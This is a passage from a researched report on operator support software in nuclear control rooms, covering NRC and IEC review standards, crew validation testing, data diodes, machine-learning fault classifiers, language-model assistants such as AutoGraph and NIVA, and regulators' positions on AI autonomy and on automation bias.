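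The NRC researchers also examined, on paper, 22 ways in which the signals or power of one feedwater valve controller could fail. Five of these failures would end automatic control and require an operator to take over. The screens would contain information about all five, but no alarm would sound. The other 17 would leave the controller working with some loss of function, and 8 of those would give the operators no indication.

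In one of the 17 cases, the displayed water level in a steam generator would drop to zero while the controller kept working correctly. An operator who believed the display might add water and cause the upset they were trying to prevent. The researchers thought a trip was unlikely because other level readings would contradict the bad one.

### What the regulator recommends

The 2025 report updates work that Brookhaven National Laboratory did for the NRC. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010), in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, concluded that problems with these systems were prevalent in the plants that used them. The problems could trip a reactor, start equipment unexpectedly or make a bad sensor look like a real disturbance. According to an older count in the NRC report, digital systems were involved in 385 events over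 about five years from 1994, or 8 percent of the event reports that plants submitted.

The display guidelines from O'Hara and colleagues covered the condition of the digital system, notice of changes in it, and the source and quality of information. The version that the NRC adopted in 2020 also has a section on backups. Several of its guidelines apply directly to a support system:

- The screen should include a sign that the system is working, and operators should be able to request a check without disturbing the plant.
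- An alarm should sound when the system can no longer do its job.
- Operators should be able to tell measured values from calculated ones.
- The screen should mark data that failed a check, and also data that the system could not check.
- Backups should be available, and the screen should help operators switch to them.

Distinguishing failed data from unchecked data is useful because an unchecked reading may still be right, and an experienced operator may want to use it. The guidelines rest on earlier standards, experiments, plant events and expert review, which is a reasonable basis but a weaker one than a trial showing that crews with these features notice failures sooner. The NRC report calls for more research with professional operators, since many of the experiments used students and very simple systems.

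### Working without the system

Once a crew knows that the support system has failed, it has to take over the system's work. The NRC report describes crews whose computer-based emergency procedures failed during training on a full-scope simulator. The software had been collecting readings, working through the logic of each step and keeping track of the crew's place in the procedures. With it, one or two people could run the procedures while the supervisor concentrated on planning and diagnosis. When it failed, the crews went back to paper procedures, which again required three people.

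The crews switched back to paper successfully. But the failure came early in the scenario, and the crews were new to the software, so they were returning to a method they knew well. A crew that had relied on the software for ten years might find the switch much harder, particularly if its newer members had never run an emergency on paper.

The life-support experiment provides limited evidence about which skills fade first. At the end, all the students worked without the software. Those who had used the first two versions, which left them in control of the system, were better at stabilizing it than they had been at the start. Those whose software had carried out the actions were slightly worse. Diagnosis did not suffer in any group. These results are encouraging for a system that gives advice and leaves the actions to operators, but the students had used the software for only two hours, and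 skills that operators rarely use could fade over months or years.

The obvious remedy is for crews to practice without the system. The NRC report cites research in which training in manual work significantly improved people's recovery after automation failed. That evidence comes partly from students learning air traffic control, so a nuclear plant cannot use it to decide how often its crews should practice. A sensible exercise would include a failure partway through a procedure, when the crew must also work out which steps are complete and whether the last valve moved.

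## How is such a system specified, tested and approved?

A plant that wants a support system has to specify what the system should do, test it with crews and show that it does not weaken safety. Since October 2025 there has been an international standard for this work, *Nuclear facilities* (2025), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as IEC 63435. It applies to systems whose conceptual design starts after publication, though plants can also use it to upgrade older ones. It covers software for maintenance engineers and emergency staff as well as for the control room. IEC publications are recommendations, so the standard binds a plant only if a regulator or a contract requires it.

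### What the international standard adds

IEC 63435 supplements IEC 60964, the standard for main control rooms. The 2018 edition of IEC 60964, *Nuclear power plants*, sets requirements for choosing the control room's functions, organizing its displays and controls, and checking the design. It mentions operator support in one clause but gives no specific design requirements for it; IEC 63435 adds these.

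The new standard defines a support system by the mental work it assists, such as judging the situation and planning a response. According to a note, these systems can offer controls "in very rare cases", such as one family of computer-based procedures. The 2013 Idaho prototype would be one of these cases because it had soft controls and automatic execution. The final version had neither, so it is closer to the ordinary definition.

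The IEC standard lists seven basic functions: monitoring, detection, validation, diagnosis, prediction, mitigation and recovery. These are the Idaho designers' six steps plus prediction. The standard also lists weaknesses that might justify a support system, including failure to cross-check critical indicators and distraction by other control-room activity. The US industry's safety body reported much the same lapses in 2010.

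But a plant with these weaknesses doesn't necessarily need new software. The standard warns that a support system might not bring a net benefit, and advises designers to consider its effects on job satisfaction, motivation and workload. It also recommends involving future users early, starting with the analysis of whether they need the system.

In the standard's most useful test, the designers must demonstrate that the crew can complete each of its safety tasks within the time limit set by the plant's safety analysis. They should also show that the crew would have enough time if the support system failed and only the basic displays were left. For example, if the limit is 30 minutes and a task takes 12 minutes with the system and 24 without it, the crew has a margin of 6 minutes when the system fails. If the task took 33 minutes without the system, the plant would depend on software that was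 supposed to be optional.

The IEC standard requires ("shall") that the time limit be met, but only recommends ("should") showing that the crew could also meet it without the support system.

### The American review

The NRC reviews control rooms with two main documents. One of them, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), covers the process an applicant follows to design and test a control room that suits the people who work in it. Its twelve elements run from managing the design program to monitoring crews after installation. The second element is a review of operating experience, in which an applicant that plans to use a computerized support system should describe the human factors problems associated with such systems.

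The other document, NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, or NUREG-0700, covers the displays and controls. Its second revision listed computerized operator support systems as a separate type. The 2020 revision instead grouped aids for analyzing a situation and making decisions under automation, which makes sense because they automate part of the crew's thinking. In January 2026, O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) added a section on how the control room's displays and other resources work together. That section applies directly to a support system, which adds another display that takes some of the crew's attention.

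Neither document is legally binding, and a reviewer can accept a design that departs from the criteria in NUREG-0700. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations also lets a company modify an existing plant without prior approval if the change leaves the license's technical specifications alone and meets a set of safety criteria. A display that only advises is probably more likely to qualify than software that moves valves, which gives companies another reason to prefer advice.

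The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large light-water plants, so a full review under it could be excessive for new types of reactor. Some new designs may have no conventional control room, or may not depend on human action for safety. Under the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), staff therefore fit the review to the plant. They describe how people will run it, identify the tasks that are both important for safety and hard to perform reliably, and choose which design activities and standards to examine. The guidance is mainly for applications under Part 53.

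### Safety-related or not?

US regulations class equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it to do any of three things during and after the accidents the plant is designed to withstand: keep the reactor coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or limit a release of radiation. The protection system qualifies, but a program that only recommends procedures normally would not, since the plant can shut down safely without it.

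The classification is based on what the plant relies on and doesn't measure how much harm a wrong message could do. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water because they misunderstood the plant's condition. A support system with the same wrong diagnosis could have encouraged them to do so, even if it had no connection to the pumps.

An applicant therefore has to deal with the influence of non-safety software in other ways, such as giving the crew a separate source of evidence. NRC reviewers look for displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are independent of the plant's normal digital systems and different from them. The crew can use these to check the support system's advice, provided that the advice has not already led them to stop looking for other evidence.

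The applicant should also treat bad output as a hazard in itself. NUREG-0711 calls for the applicant to assess how failures of automation and instruments would affect the crew and might interfere with the human actions most important to safety. The applicant then has to specify how the crew will notice each failure, what backup they will have and which procedure will direct them to it.

The classification becomes harder to defend once a plant relies on the advice. The trip that the crew avoided in the Idaho leak demonstration was meant mainly to protect pumps. But if a company relaxed a rule that protects the core because it expected software to find the fault in time, the plant would be relying on the software for safety. The company would then have to justify a higher class, with stricter software standards, or prove that the crew could manage without the advice.

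### From a list of functions to a prototype

NUREG-0711 starts by dividing the plant's functions between people and machines. It favors automation when a response has to be very fast, very precise or very repetitive. A function that requires action within seconds of a pump trip, for instance, should probably be automatic. People should do work that needs knowledge and judgment. They should sometimes also do work that a machine could do, so that they stay alert and understand the plant well enough to take over.

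The applicant has to add up all the work that people must do, including monitoring the automation and detecting its failures, and show that these duties do not interfere with one another. If a demineralizer leaks, for example, the software might diagnose the fault and a reactor operator might move the valves. The applicant should also be able to say who must check the diagnosis.

The next stage, task analysis, breaks each job into the alarms, readings, decisions, actions and communication it requires. It has to cover the use of support aids and the backup response when automation fails. For the most important actions, the applicant determines the time available by analyzing the plant's behavior, compares it with the time the crew needs, and adds a margin. The crew's time includes diagnosing the fault and choosing a response. For the leaking demineralizer, it would also include the emergency-status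 procedure that the Idaho designers mostly left out.

Designers then test the interface with operators. Under NUREG-0711, these tests can collect opinions as well as measured performance, as long as the applicant states the purpose of the test and explains how the results affected the design. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* describes trials of this kind, which put a partly digital control board in a full-scope simulator. The applicant needs a different kind of test to show that the finished control room is safe.

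### Validating the whole control room

In integrated system validation, crews work through realistic events to test whether the equipment, software, procedures and staffing together support safe operation. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*. An existing plant may not need it for a minor change, but the NRC expects it when a modification changes people's tasks or makes them more demanding. A system that changes how crews diagnose faults would probably not count as minor.

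The simulator should reproduce the complete control room, including displays the test does not require, the lighting and noise, and any delay before readings reach the screen. The people who run the validation must not have worked on the design. The participants should be representative licensed operators. The applicant should not choose its best crews or people who took part in earlier evaluations, such as the operators who tried the Idaho prototype.

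Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they do not rehearse the test scenarios. The scenarios should not include too many textbook accidents that fit the procedures well. For a support system, they should include events in which the system's diagnosis is wrong, late or missing, because otherwise the test would show only that crews do well with good advice.

NRC reviewers expect several kinds of measurement. The examples in the table apply them to the leaking demineralizer.

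| What the test measures | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether the tank level stays high enough to protect the pumps |
| Main tasks | Time to isolate the leak, steps missed and wrong actions taken |
| Handling the interface | Time spent finding displays and moving between them |
| Situation awareness | Whether the crew's account of the leak matches the simulator's |
| Workload | How demanding the operators found the event |
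| Physical fit | Whether operators can see and reach what they need |

A crew could isolate the right pipe while mistaken about what had gone wrong. It would then score well on the plant measure but poorly on the awareness measure. If the crew was using a support system, that result is a warning sign that it followed the advice without understanding it.

The applicant sets a criterion for each measure and explains its basis, which may be an engineering requirement, the performance of an existing control room or several earlier ones, or expert judgment. The applicant also states whether each measure is pass/fail or diagnostic (helping to explain what happened). Any result that misses its criterion is a "human engineering discrepancy". If the measure was pass/fail, the applicant must resolve the discrepancy before accepting the design. The applicant can leave some lesser discrepancies uncorrected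 if it justifies doing so, but it must consider whether several of them together could reduce safety.

An applicant has considerable influence over what counts as failure. If crews' acceptance of wrong advice is only a diagnostic measure, a control room could pass even if every crew followed a wrong diagnosis, as long as the automatic systems kept the plant safe. For a system described as leaving judgment with the operator, acceptance of wrong advice should be a pass/fail measure.

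Passing is also weaker evidence when few crews take part. If six crews each handle a scenario without failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. NRC guidance asks applicants to allow a margin for variation and to give the statistical and logical basis for their conclusions. With so few crews, the conclusions depend largely on the logical basis, including, for example, whether the crews succeeded because they checked the right reading or because the advice happened to be right.

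The NRC notes that a simulator test may lack the conflicts between production and safety that arise in a real plant. A real trip stops production, so crews in a real plant may be more willing than crews in a simulator to believe software that offers a way to avoid one.

### Reading plant data or sending commands

A support system only has to receive readings to diagnose faults, so engineers can connect it to the plant through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in one direction. In a typical optical version, the plant's side has only a transmitter and the support system's side has only a receiver, so no software error or stolen password can make the link carry a command back.

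A two-way network with read-only permissions looks the same to the operator as a one-way link, but its protection depends on the software that enforces the permissions. Soft controls need a path for commands, so a system that includes them cannot rely on a one-way link alone.

| Connection | What an attacker in control of the support computer could do | What operators give up |
|---|---|---|
| One-way hardware link | Display false readings and advice | Soft controls, and software that can ask for missing data again |
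| Two-way link, read-only permissions | The same, and send commands if the permissions fail | Soft controls |
| Two-way link with soft controls | The same, and send any command the control system accepts | Nothing |

A company can also split the system, putting the recommender behind a one-way link and running the procedures and soft controls on the control system. The recommender could then suggest a procedure but not open it, so the operator would have to select it by hand. This would take a few seconds and remove some of the convenience of the Idaho "Show Me" button, but a compromised recommender could not send commands to the valves.

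An attacker who cannot close a valve through the support computer might still use it to display a false diagnosis that persuades the operators to close the valve. The best protection is an instrument whose readings do not pass through that computer.

One-way links also have practical drawbacks. The support computer cannot request that the plant resend data, so it needs time stamps to detect a broken link. Engineers must load new procedures and software by another route, such as a laptop, which an attacker could use too.

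IEC expects designers to consider any security risk the operator support system creates and to follow a separate nuclear cybersecurity standard. In the United States, section 73.54 of the nuclear regulations requires plants to protect the digital systems behind safety, security and emergency functions, along with supporting systems that could harm those functions if compromised. An operator support system might fall under that rule even if it is not safety-related.

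### Is it advisory in practice?

A reviewer who wants to know whether operators would really be in charge could ask six questions, each of which calls for specific evidence:

- Can the crew perform every safety task in time without the system? The applicant would show timed simulator runs with the system off, including runs by crews who normally use it.
- Can the software act without an operator's command? The evidence would be a diagram of every data connection, and the results of tests in which engineers tried to send commands from the support computer.
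- Do crews reject wrong advice? The applicant would plant wrong diagnoses in the validation scenarios and report how many crews followed them, against a limit set beforehand.
- Is there time to check? For each type of fault, the applicant would compare the time crews took to verify the diagnosis with the time left before they had to act.
- Do crews notice when the system fails? This takes runs with frozen screens, old data and missing diagnoses, and a record of how long each crew took to find out.
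- Can an operator refuse the advice and carry on? The applicant would show runs in which crews rejected a recommendation and finished with another procedure, and a written policy that protects operators who refuse in good faith. After installation, the plant's records should show that operators sometimes do.

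## What do machine learning and language models change?

Argonne's PRO-AID diagnoses a fault from conservation laws and a diagram of the plant's piping. A machine-learning classifier is trained on examples instead, so engineers don't have to program those laws into it. They run a simulator through a set of accidents, label each run's readings with the fault that caused them, and adjust the classifier until it picks the right label.

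*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier from an earlier project involving several of the same researchers. The project team used a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor plant, to generate data from seven scenarios, then trained a long short-term memory network on it. This type of neural network processes measurements in sequence, so it can use how they change. The network identified the initial fault correctly every time.

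The 100 percent score shows that the seven scenarios can be told apart in the simulator, but not what the program would do with an eighth. A simple test would be to train it on six scenarios, give it the seventh, and count how often it declines to name a fault. Repeating this with each scenario left out in turn would give a rough idea of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

Moving from a simulator to a real plant is harder still. In their feedwater study, Nguyen and colleagues found that three main pumps had no instruments for discharge pressure or flow. A simulator can calculate both, so a classifier trained on its data might learn to depend on readings that the real plant does not have. Real sensors also drift and respond slowly, and training data that leave this out will make the task look easier than it is.

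| Question | Conservation laws, as in PRO-AID | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where does its knowledge come from? | Physics, types of component and the piping diagram | Labeled examples, mostly from simulated accidents |
| Which faults can it name? | Those that upset a balance it can calculate | Those in its training data |
| What does another plant need? | A new diagram and calibration | New examples and usually more training |
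| What can an operator check? | Which balance of mass, energy or momentum is wrong | Very little, without a separate explanation method |

A learned classifier can use patterns that nobody has written equations for, such as a change in a motor's vibration before a bearing fails. It can also use the size and timing of changes, which the original PRODIAG mostly did not use. A plant could run a classifier alongside a program like PRODIAG and investigate when they disagree, although a faulty sensor could still cause errors in both.

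### Why an unfamiliar fault can look certain

Many classifiers give each known fault a score, z, and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share for fault i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a program can identify three faults and gives them scores of 5, 1 and 0. The formula that converts scores to percentages gives the first fault about 98 percent. If a new kind of fault matches none of the three well, the scores might be −3, −7 and −8. The first fault still gets about 98 percent, because the formula depends only on the gaps between scores. The percentages must add up to 100, so the program can't assign any of the total to "something else" unless the designers add that option.

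Designers can have the program measure how far the readings are from anything in its training data, and withhold the diagnosis if the distance exceeds a set limit. If the limit is too strict, the program will withhold its diagnosis whenever an ordinary upset puts the plant in a state slightly different from those it was trained on. MSET, Argonne's older sensor-checking program, had a similar problem with plant states outside its library.

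Another approach is to list every fault that the program cannot rule out. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of test cases to work out how long the list must be to include the right fault, say, 95 percent of the time. An operator might find three candidates more useful than one overconfident answer. But the 95 percent figure holds only if new faults resemble the test cases, so it does not apply to a fault that nobody simulated.

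### What an explanation gives the operator

Some explanation methods vary one reading at a time and record how much the classifier's answer changes. The screen can then list the readings that affected the answer most. For a suspected leak, these might be the tank level and the letdown flow, so the operator would know which readings to check.

Such a list explains the program's answer but not what is happening in the plant. If the tank's level sensor has failed, the list may correctly rank tank level first even though the diagnosis is wrong. Plant readings also move together, so changing one alone can create a combination that could never occur, and the classifier's response to it may mean little.

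A probability becomes more useful when it is combined with the consequences of acting. The advice software that Abbas and colleagues tested on a simulated chemical plant did this with an influence diagram, which links possible causes, actions and outcomes. It rates an action by its expected value:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

P(h | e) is the probability of cause h given the evidence e, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the true cause. For example, the evidence might give a 90 percent chance that a flow meter is faulty and a 10 percent chance that a pipe is leaking. Isolating the pipe loses 10 units of production either way. Carrying on loses nothing if the meter is faulty, but 200 units if the pipe is leaking. The expected loss is 10 units for isolating the pipe and 20 for carrying on, so isolation is better even though a leak is unlikely. An operator who saw only "faulty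 meter, 90%" would probably carry on.

The values in U are judgments a designer made before the event about what matters. For an operator to keep real control of the decision, the screen should show those judgments as well as the probabilities.

A separate program in the same experiment used reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions in a simulation and received a score for each. The score was the negative of the total distance between the plant's readings and their target values. Software trained this way will suggest settings that bring those readings back to target. It would not account for wear on a valve, or the benefit of waiting for a field operator's report, unless someone added these to the score.

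The experiment cannot separate the effect of an explanation on people's decisions from the effect of the advice itself, because the comparison group had no advice. A more useful test would give two groups of crews the same wrong diagnoses, include an explanation for only one group, and count how many diagnoses each group rejected.

Abbas and colleagues also propose an extension that uses plant data and the operator's actions to predict when the operator is likely to fail. The software could then change the help it offers, or take over control and ask for approval to automate the recovery. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which the operator judges the software. The software would also be asking for approval when, by its own estimate, the operator was least able to consider the request.

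### Language models that find and explain

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It can give a fluent but false answer, so developers of nuclear assistants usually connect it to a search system. The search system finds relevant passages, the model bases its answer on them, and the screen links the answer to its sources.

The search often uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "charging pump stopped" could find an old report that says "CVCS pump breaker opened", even though the two share only one word. But instructions to open and to close the same valve can also get very similar lists, as can the procedures for two units at one site, so the search can return the wrong one. A citation helps only if the reader opens the cited document and notices which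 unit it covers.

The Idaho recommender avoids this by opening an approved procedure without changing its wording. A language model that summarizes the procedure might drop a caution or merge two steps. Control-room assistants could use the model to find the page and then display the original text.

Argonne has tried a different combination, described in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. PRO-AID makes the diagnosis and passes it to a "symbolic engine", which structures the reasoning. A language model then generates a plain-language explanation of the fault for the operators, within limits set by the engine. This could supply the translation of PRO-AID's output that the 2017 Idaho prototype lacked.

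According to the press release that Enlit World quotes, the engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations", meaning false statements that the model makes up. It could plausibly stop the model from naming a pump that isn't in PRO-AID's output, but it could not correct a wrong diagnosis by PRO-AID. The operators would then receive a clear explanation of the wrong fault, which may be harder to doubt than a vague highlighted region.

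*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* goes further by having an agent draft a new procedure. This is a radical step for a support system because nobody has validated the instructions before the fault occurs.

### AutoGraph and the steps between the steps

One line in a written procedure can require several actions on a digital control board. To check one pressure, an operator may have to open a menu, choose a system, open a diagram and find the reading. AutoGraph, which Xiao and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds the steps to the reading and clicks through them.

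First, a tracking program runs in the background while people use the simulator. It records each mouse click and key press, along with its time, its screen position and an image of the surrounding area. The researchers then map the interface by hand as a knowledge graph. Each menu, diagram or reading is a point on the graph with a name and a screen position, and links show which items contain others.

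Given a procedure step, AutoGraph looks for the matching item and traces the links that lead to it. For one pressure reading, the route runs from the opening screen through a flowchart menu, the nuclear island and a diagram to the reading. If the route has several moves, the software labels the instruction a "multi-action step", which may deserve extra care because people have more chances to slip. Xiao and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy in detecting these steps, but that result follows almost directly from how the steps are defined.

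The execution module then carries out the route by simulating mouse clicks. Xiao and colleagues preferred to copy the operator's own path rather than read the value directly from the plant's data. They argue that people will trust the result more because they can watch the screens change. Their experiment measured time, so it does not test that argument.

The study compared the software with six graduate students in nuclear science on a full-scope simulator. The students worked through five tasks with 29 steps in all, each a check of whether a reading had a stated value. They did not have to diagnose faults, choose procedures or operate equipment. The fastest student would win a reward, to create time pressure. None of the students skipped a step. They used a paper card, circling each instruction before carrying it out and crossing it off afterwards, a method plants use to prevent omissions.

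AutoGraph was faster than the students in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising, since the software had a map of the screens, while the students had to find their way around and mark a card. The result supports using AutoGraph to collect readings, but it does not show whether a crew would manage an upset better with it.

The researchers saw two errors on a single check of whether a pressure was 7018684.0 pascals. They used AutoGraph's route and a model of human thought and movement to estimate that the check takes about 37 seconds and goes wrong 0.8 percent of the time. If each student made the check once, the observed error rate was two in six. Six students in a race are a poor basis for an error rate, but the gap suggests that the estimate left something out, possibly the difficulty of reading a seven-digit number. A procedure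 writer could have printed the pressure as 7.02 megapascals.

AutoGraph's map also has to stay correct. If an upgrade moves a button, a click at the old position could land on something else. A misplaced click matters little on a page of readings but could matter a great deal near a soft control. Xiao and colleagues list adapting to interface changes as future work.

In the proposed workflow for upsets, the operator identifies the type of fault and decides to start the procedure. The software then retrieves the procedure and works out the route through it. That route can also be used to check whether the operator followed the procedure. The longer-term prospect in the paper's abstract is "fully automated execution with minimal operator input".

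Used that way, AutoGraph would be equivalent to automatic execution in the 2013 Idaho prototype and would need the same stop button. Its actions would also need their own label in the plant's records, since a simulated click can look just like an operator's. Combining AutoGraph with the seven-scenario classifier could leave the operator with only one decision, whether to accept the diagnosis, and fewer reasons to visit the screens that might contradict it.

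### What American plants use in late 2026

According to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news summary, IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been able to bring AI into their operations that year and that most had done so. Much of this activity is document search rather than AI in the control room. Plants produce enormous amounts of paperwork to show they comply with regulations, and experienced staff who remember how earlier problems were solved are retiring.

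The most widely available product is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), announced in August that plants across North America could use it if they belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which helped create it. One part answers questions in plain language and cites its sources. Another finds reports of similar events at other plants. Both had been through a six-month pilot.

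Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that NIVA combines models trained on public NRC documents with industry material, including operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors, uses NIVA. Atomic Canyon says that users have started to see benefits, but its announcement gives no figures for time saved or wrong answers.

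Diablo Canyon in California was an earlier customer. In The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025), a plant executive estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. That is the working time of more than seven full-time employees. She called the software a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now".

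Equipment monitoring is closer to what an operator support system does. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs, procedures and design documents to help staff diagnose equipment problems and deal with alarms. The company says that several plants already use it and have seen "significant improvements" in response time, but it does not name the plants or quantify the improvements. Its announcement is mainly about engineers rather than control-room crews.

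Other tools make forecasts or help review inspection data. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear on software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling-water reactors, and the IAEA gave the project a 2025 innovation award, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team using AI to review inspection data during a maintenance outage, when delays are expensive.

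None of these accounts describes a system that recommends a procedure to a licensed crew during an upset, but crews may begin to receive machine advice indirectly. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and planned to pilot it later in 2026. An engineer might ask it why a pump keeps tripping, then telephone the control room with the answer. None of the design rules for a screen on the control board would apply to that advice.

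Buyers also have trouble comparing these products. In September 2025, when Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory agreed to develop standard tests of quality and reliability, the American Nuclear Society noted that the field had none. Such tests would help buyers, but Atomic Canyon sells an assistant and so has an interest in what they measure.

### What the regulators say about autonomy

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out shared principles. The regulators sort AI by how much it does on its own and how serious a failure would be. The examples in the bottom row of the table come from the regulators, and those in the other two rows are illustrations.

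| | People can check the output before acting on it | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: searching old event reports | Region 2: reordering routine spare parts |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: optimizing control and protection |

The regulators separate the right-hand column from the left partly by time. In region 4, people might be able to check the output in principle, but not soon enough. The same support system could therefore belong to region 3 during a slow leak and come close to region 4 in a fast upset.

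The three regulators also distinguish automation, which follows rules fixed in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations it was not programmed for. By that definition, a reactor protection system and a recommender that looks up responses in a table are both automated. A language model that drafts a new procedure during an upset would be much closer to autonomy, even if it never operated any equipment.

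One of their examples is AI that advises control-room operators. In 2024 they knew of no standard specific to it, so they expected a plant to identify which existing standards applied, find the gaps and add protection where needed. The international standard for operator support systems, published in 2025, should make that easier. They also advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, and note that AI may be the wrong choice.

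The three regulators write that once a machine makes decisions, the human "may or may not be responsible" for its behavior, and that this could affect operator licensing and future rules. Their paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance in any of the three countries, and one regulator's approval of an AI system does not bind the others. In its summary, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission stresses that AI's security problems can be worse than those of ordinary software, and that an AI system is only as good as its data.

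According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a review published in October 2024 found its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. The agency's web pages now call the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 29, 2026, but NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the new name refers to the same systems as before.

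The review found eight possible gaps. One is "implied manual actions", where guidance tacitly relies on a person to do something. Another is in the guidance on air, temperature and radiation levels in the control room. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this guidance exists to protect the people inside and might have to focus on equipment if a plant ran autonomously. The list also includes training and human factors, under "miscellaneous".

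The NRC has also been practicing how to review machine-learning software that monitors equipment. The agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* include a trial safety analysis and evaluation of such software. Richard Vilim of Argonne, who worked on PRO-AID, helped present it in 2025, and a draft report was on the agenda in March 2026. The trial should be more informative than another statement of principles, because someone has to decide what evidence would be enough.

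Stephen Saunders, a technology analyst, argues in an opinion piece for Fierce Network that the NRC was wrong to treat AI as just another software component. He thinks the agency's recent research shows it is changing its mind. He is more worried about the NRC's capacity, because the Trump administration has proposed cutting its 2027 budget by about 8 percent and eliminating nearly 200 positions.

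The IAEA does not license plants, and its award to Blue Wave was for a forecasting tool. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a much more ambitious vision was presented at the agency's AI symposium in December 2025 by Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy, in which people would intervene in less than 5 percent of normal operation. Normal operation is already highly automated, and the figure does not cover the harder question of who would handle an upset.

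### Can paperwork be dangerous?

People act on plant documents, so using AI for document work carries risk, although developers often describe it as the low-risk use because a document can't operate equipment. A safety analysis supports the setpoint at which a reactor trips, and a procedure names the valve an operator should close. If a language model puts the wrong valve in a procedure and nobody notices, a support system could diagnose a fault correctly and then show the operator incorrect instructions.

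The three regulators give an example of software that seemed to have nothing to do with reactor safety but still affected it. A plant uses AI to study its maintenance data and decides that it can service the turbine less often. The turbine then trips more frequently, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. The regulators warn that an undetected error in region 3 of their scheme could significantly affect safety, so people must check the output thoroughly.

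In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf warn more broadly that AI companies' investments in the firms that would supply their power could create conflicts of interest and weaken safety culture. AI companies want large amounts of electricity sooner than nuclear construction can normally provide it, and have been pressing for faster deployment. They and nuclear suppliers also propose using AI in the industry's own processes. Khlaaf told 404 Media that Bahran's slides were "quite concerning", and objected to combining AI-written safety analysis with so little human intervention.

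FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a Department of Energy experiment in which AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page license application in one day. A team would normally take four to six weeks.

People who use these tools reply that an expert still checks the result. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory said that AI gets a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that an expert has to examine it and remains responsible. He added that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming, who is using a language model to link established simulations of nuclear fuel, said the model would not invent new physics or methods. Speaking at a symposium about the NRC's own use of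 AI, an agency official said that NRC experts are "always validating".

This is a reasonable answer if reviewers check the text as carefully as they would a colleague's draft. Taken literally, Harter's estimate implies that the equivalent of 21 to 62 pages of work would remain in a 208-page application. That work would be scattered, and a reviewer would have to find it among pages that are correct and equally well written.

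Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that this is the weakest part of the process. He works at the Breakthrough Institute, which generally supports nuclear power, so opposition to the industry is unlikely to explain his criticism. Citing evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work, he writes that experts who use accurate AI check less independently, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice its errors. He treats this automation bias as a problem of people and organizations that a better model would not remove.

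The NRC has an AI tool for staff who review applications to raise a plant's power output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes it as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment", with selected documents and preset questions to keep its answers traceable. Applicants could soon use AI to draft pages that the NRC's AI helps to review. If both tools rely on similar models, they may miss the same mistake, as two fault monitors can when they share a bad sensor.

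Companies and the NRC could test how well expert reviewers check AI-drafted documents by inserting known errors, such as a wrong valve number or a setpoint in the wrong units, and counting how many the reviewers find. Comparing those counts with the same reviewers' results on documents written by people would show whether they still catch the errors the industry says they will.
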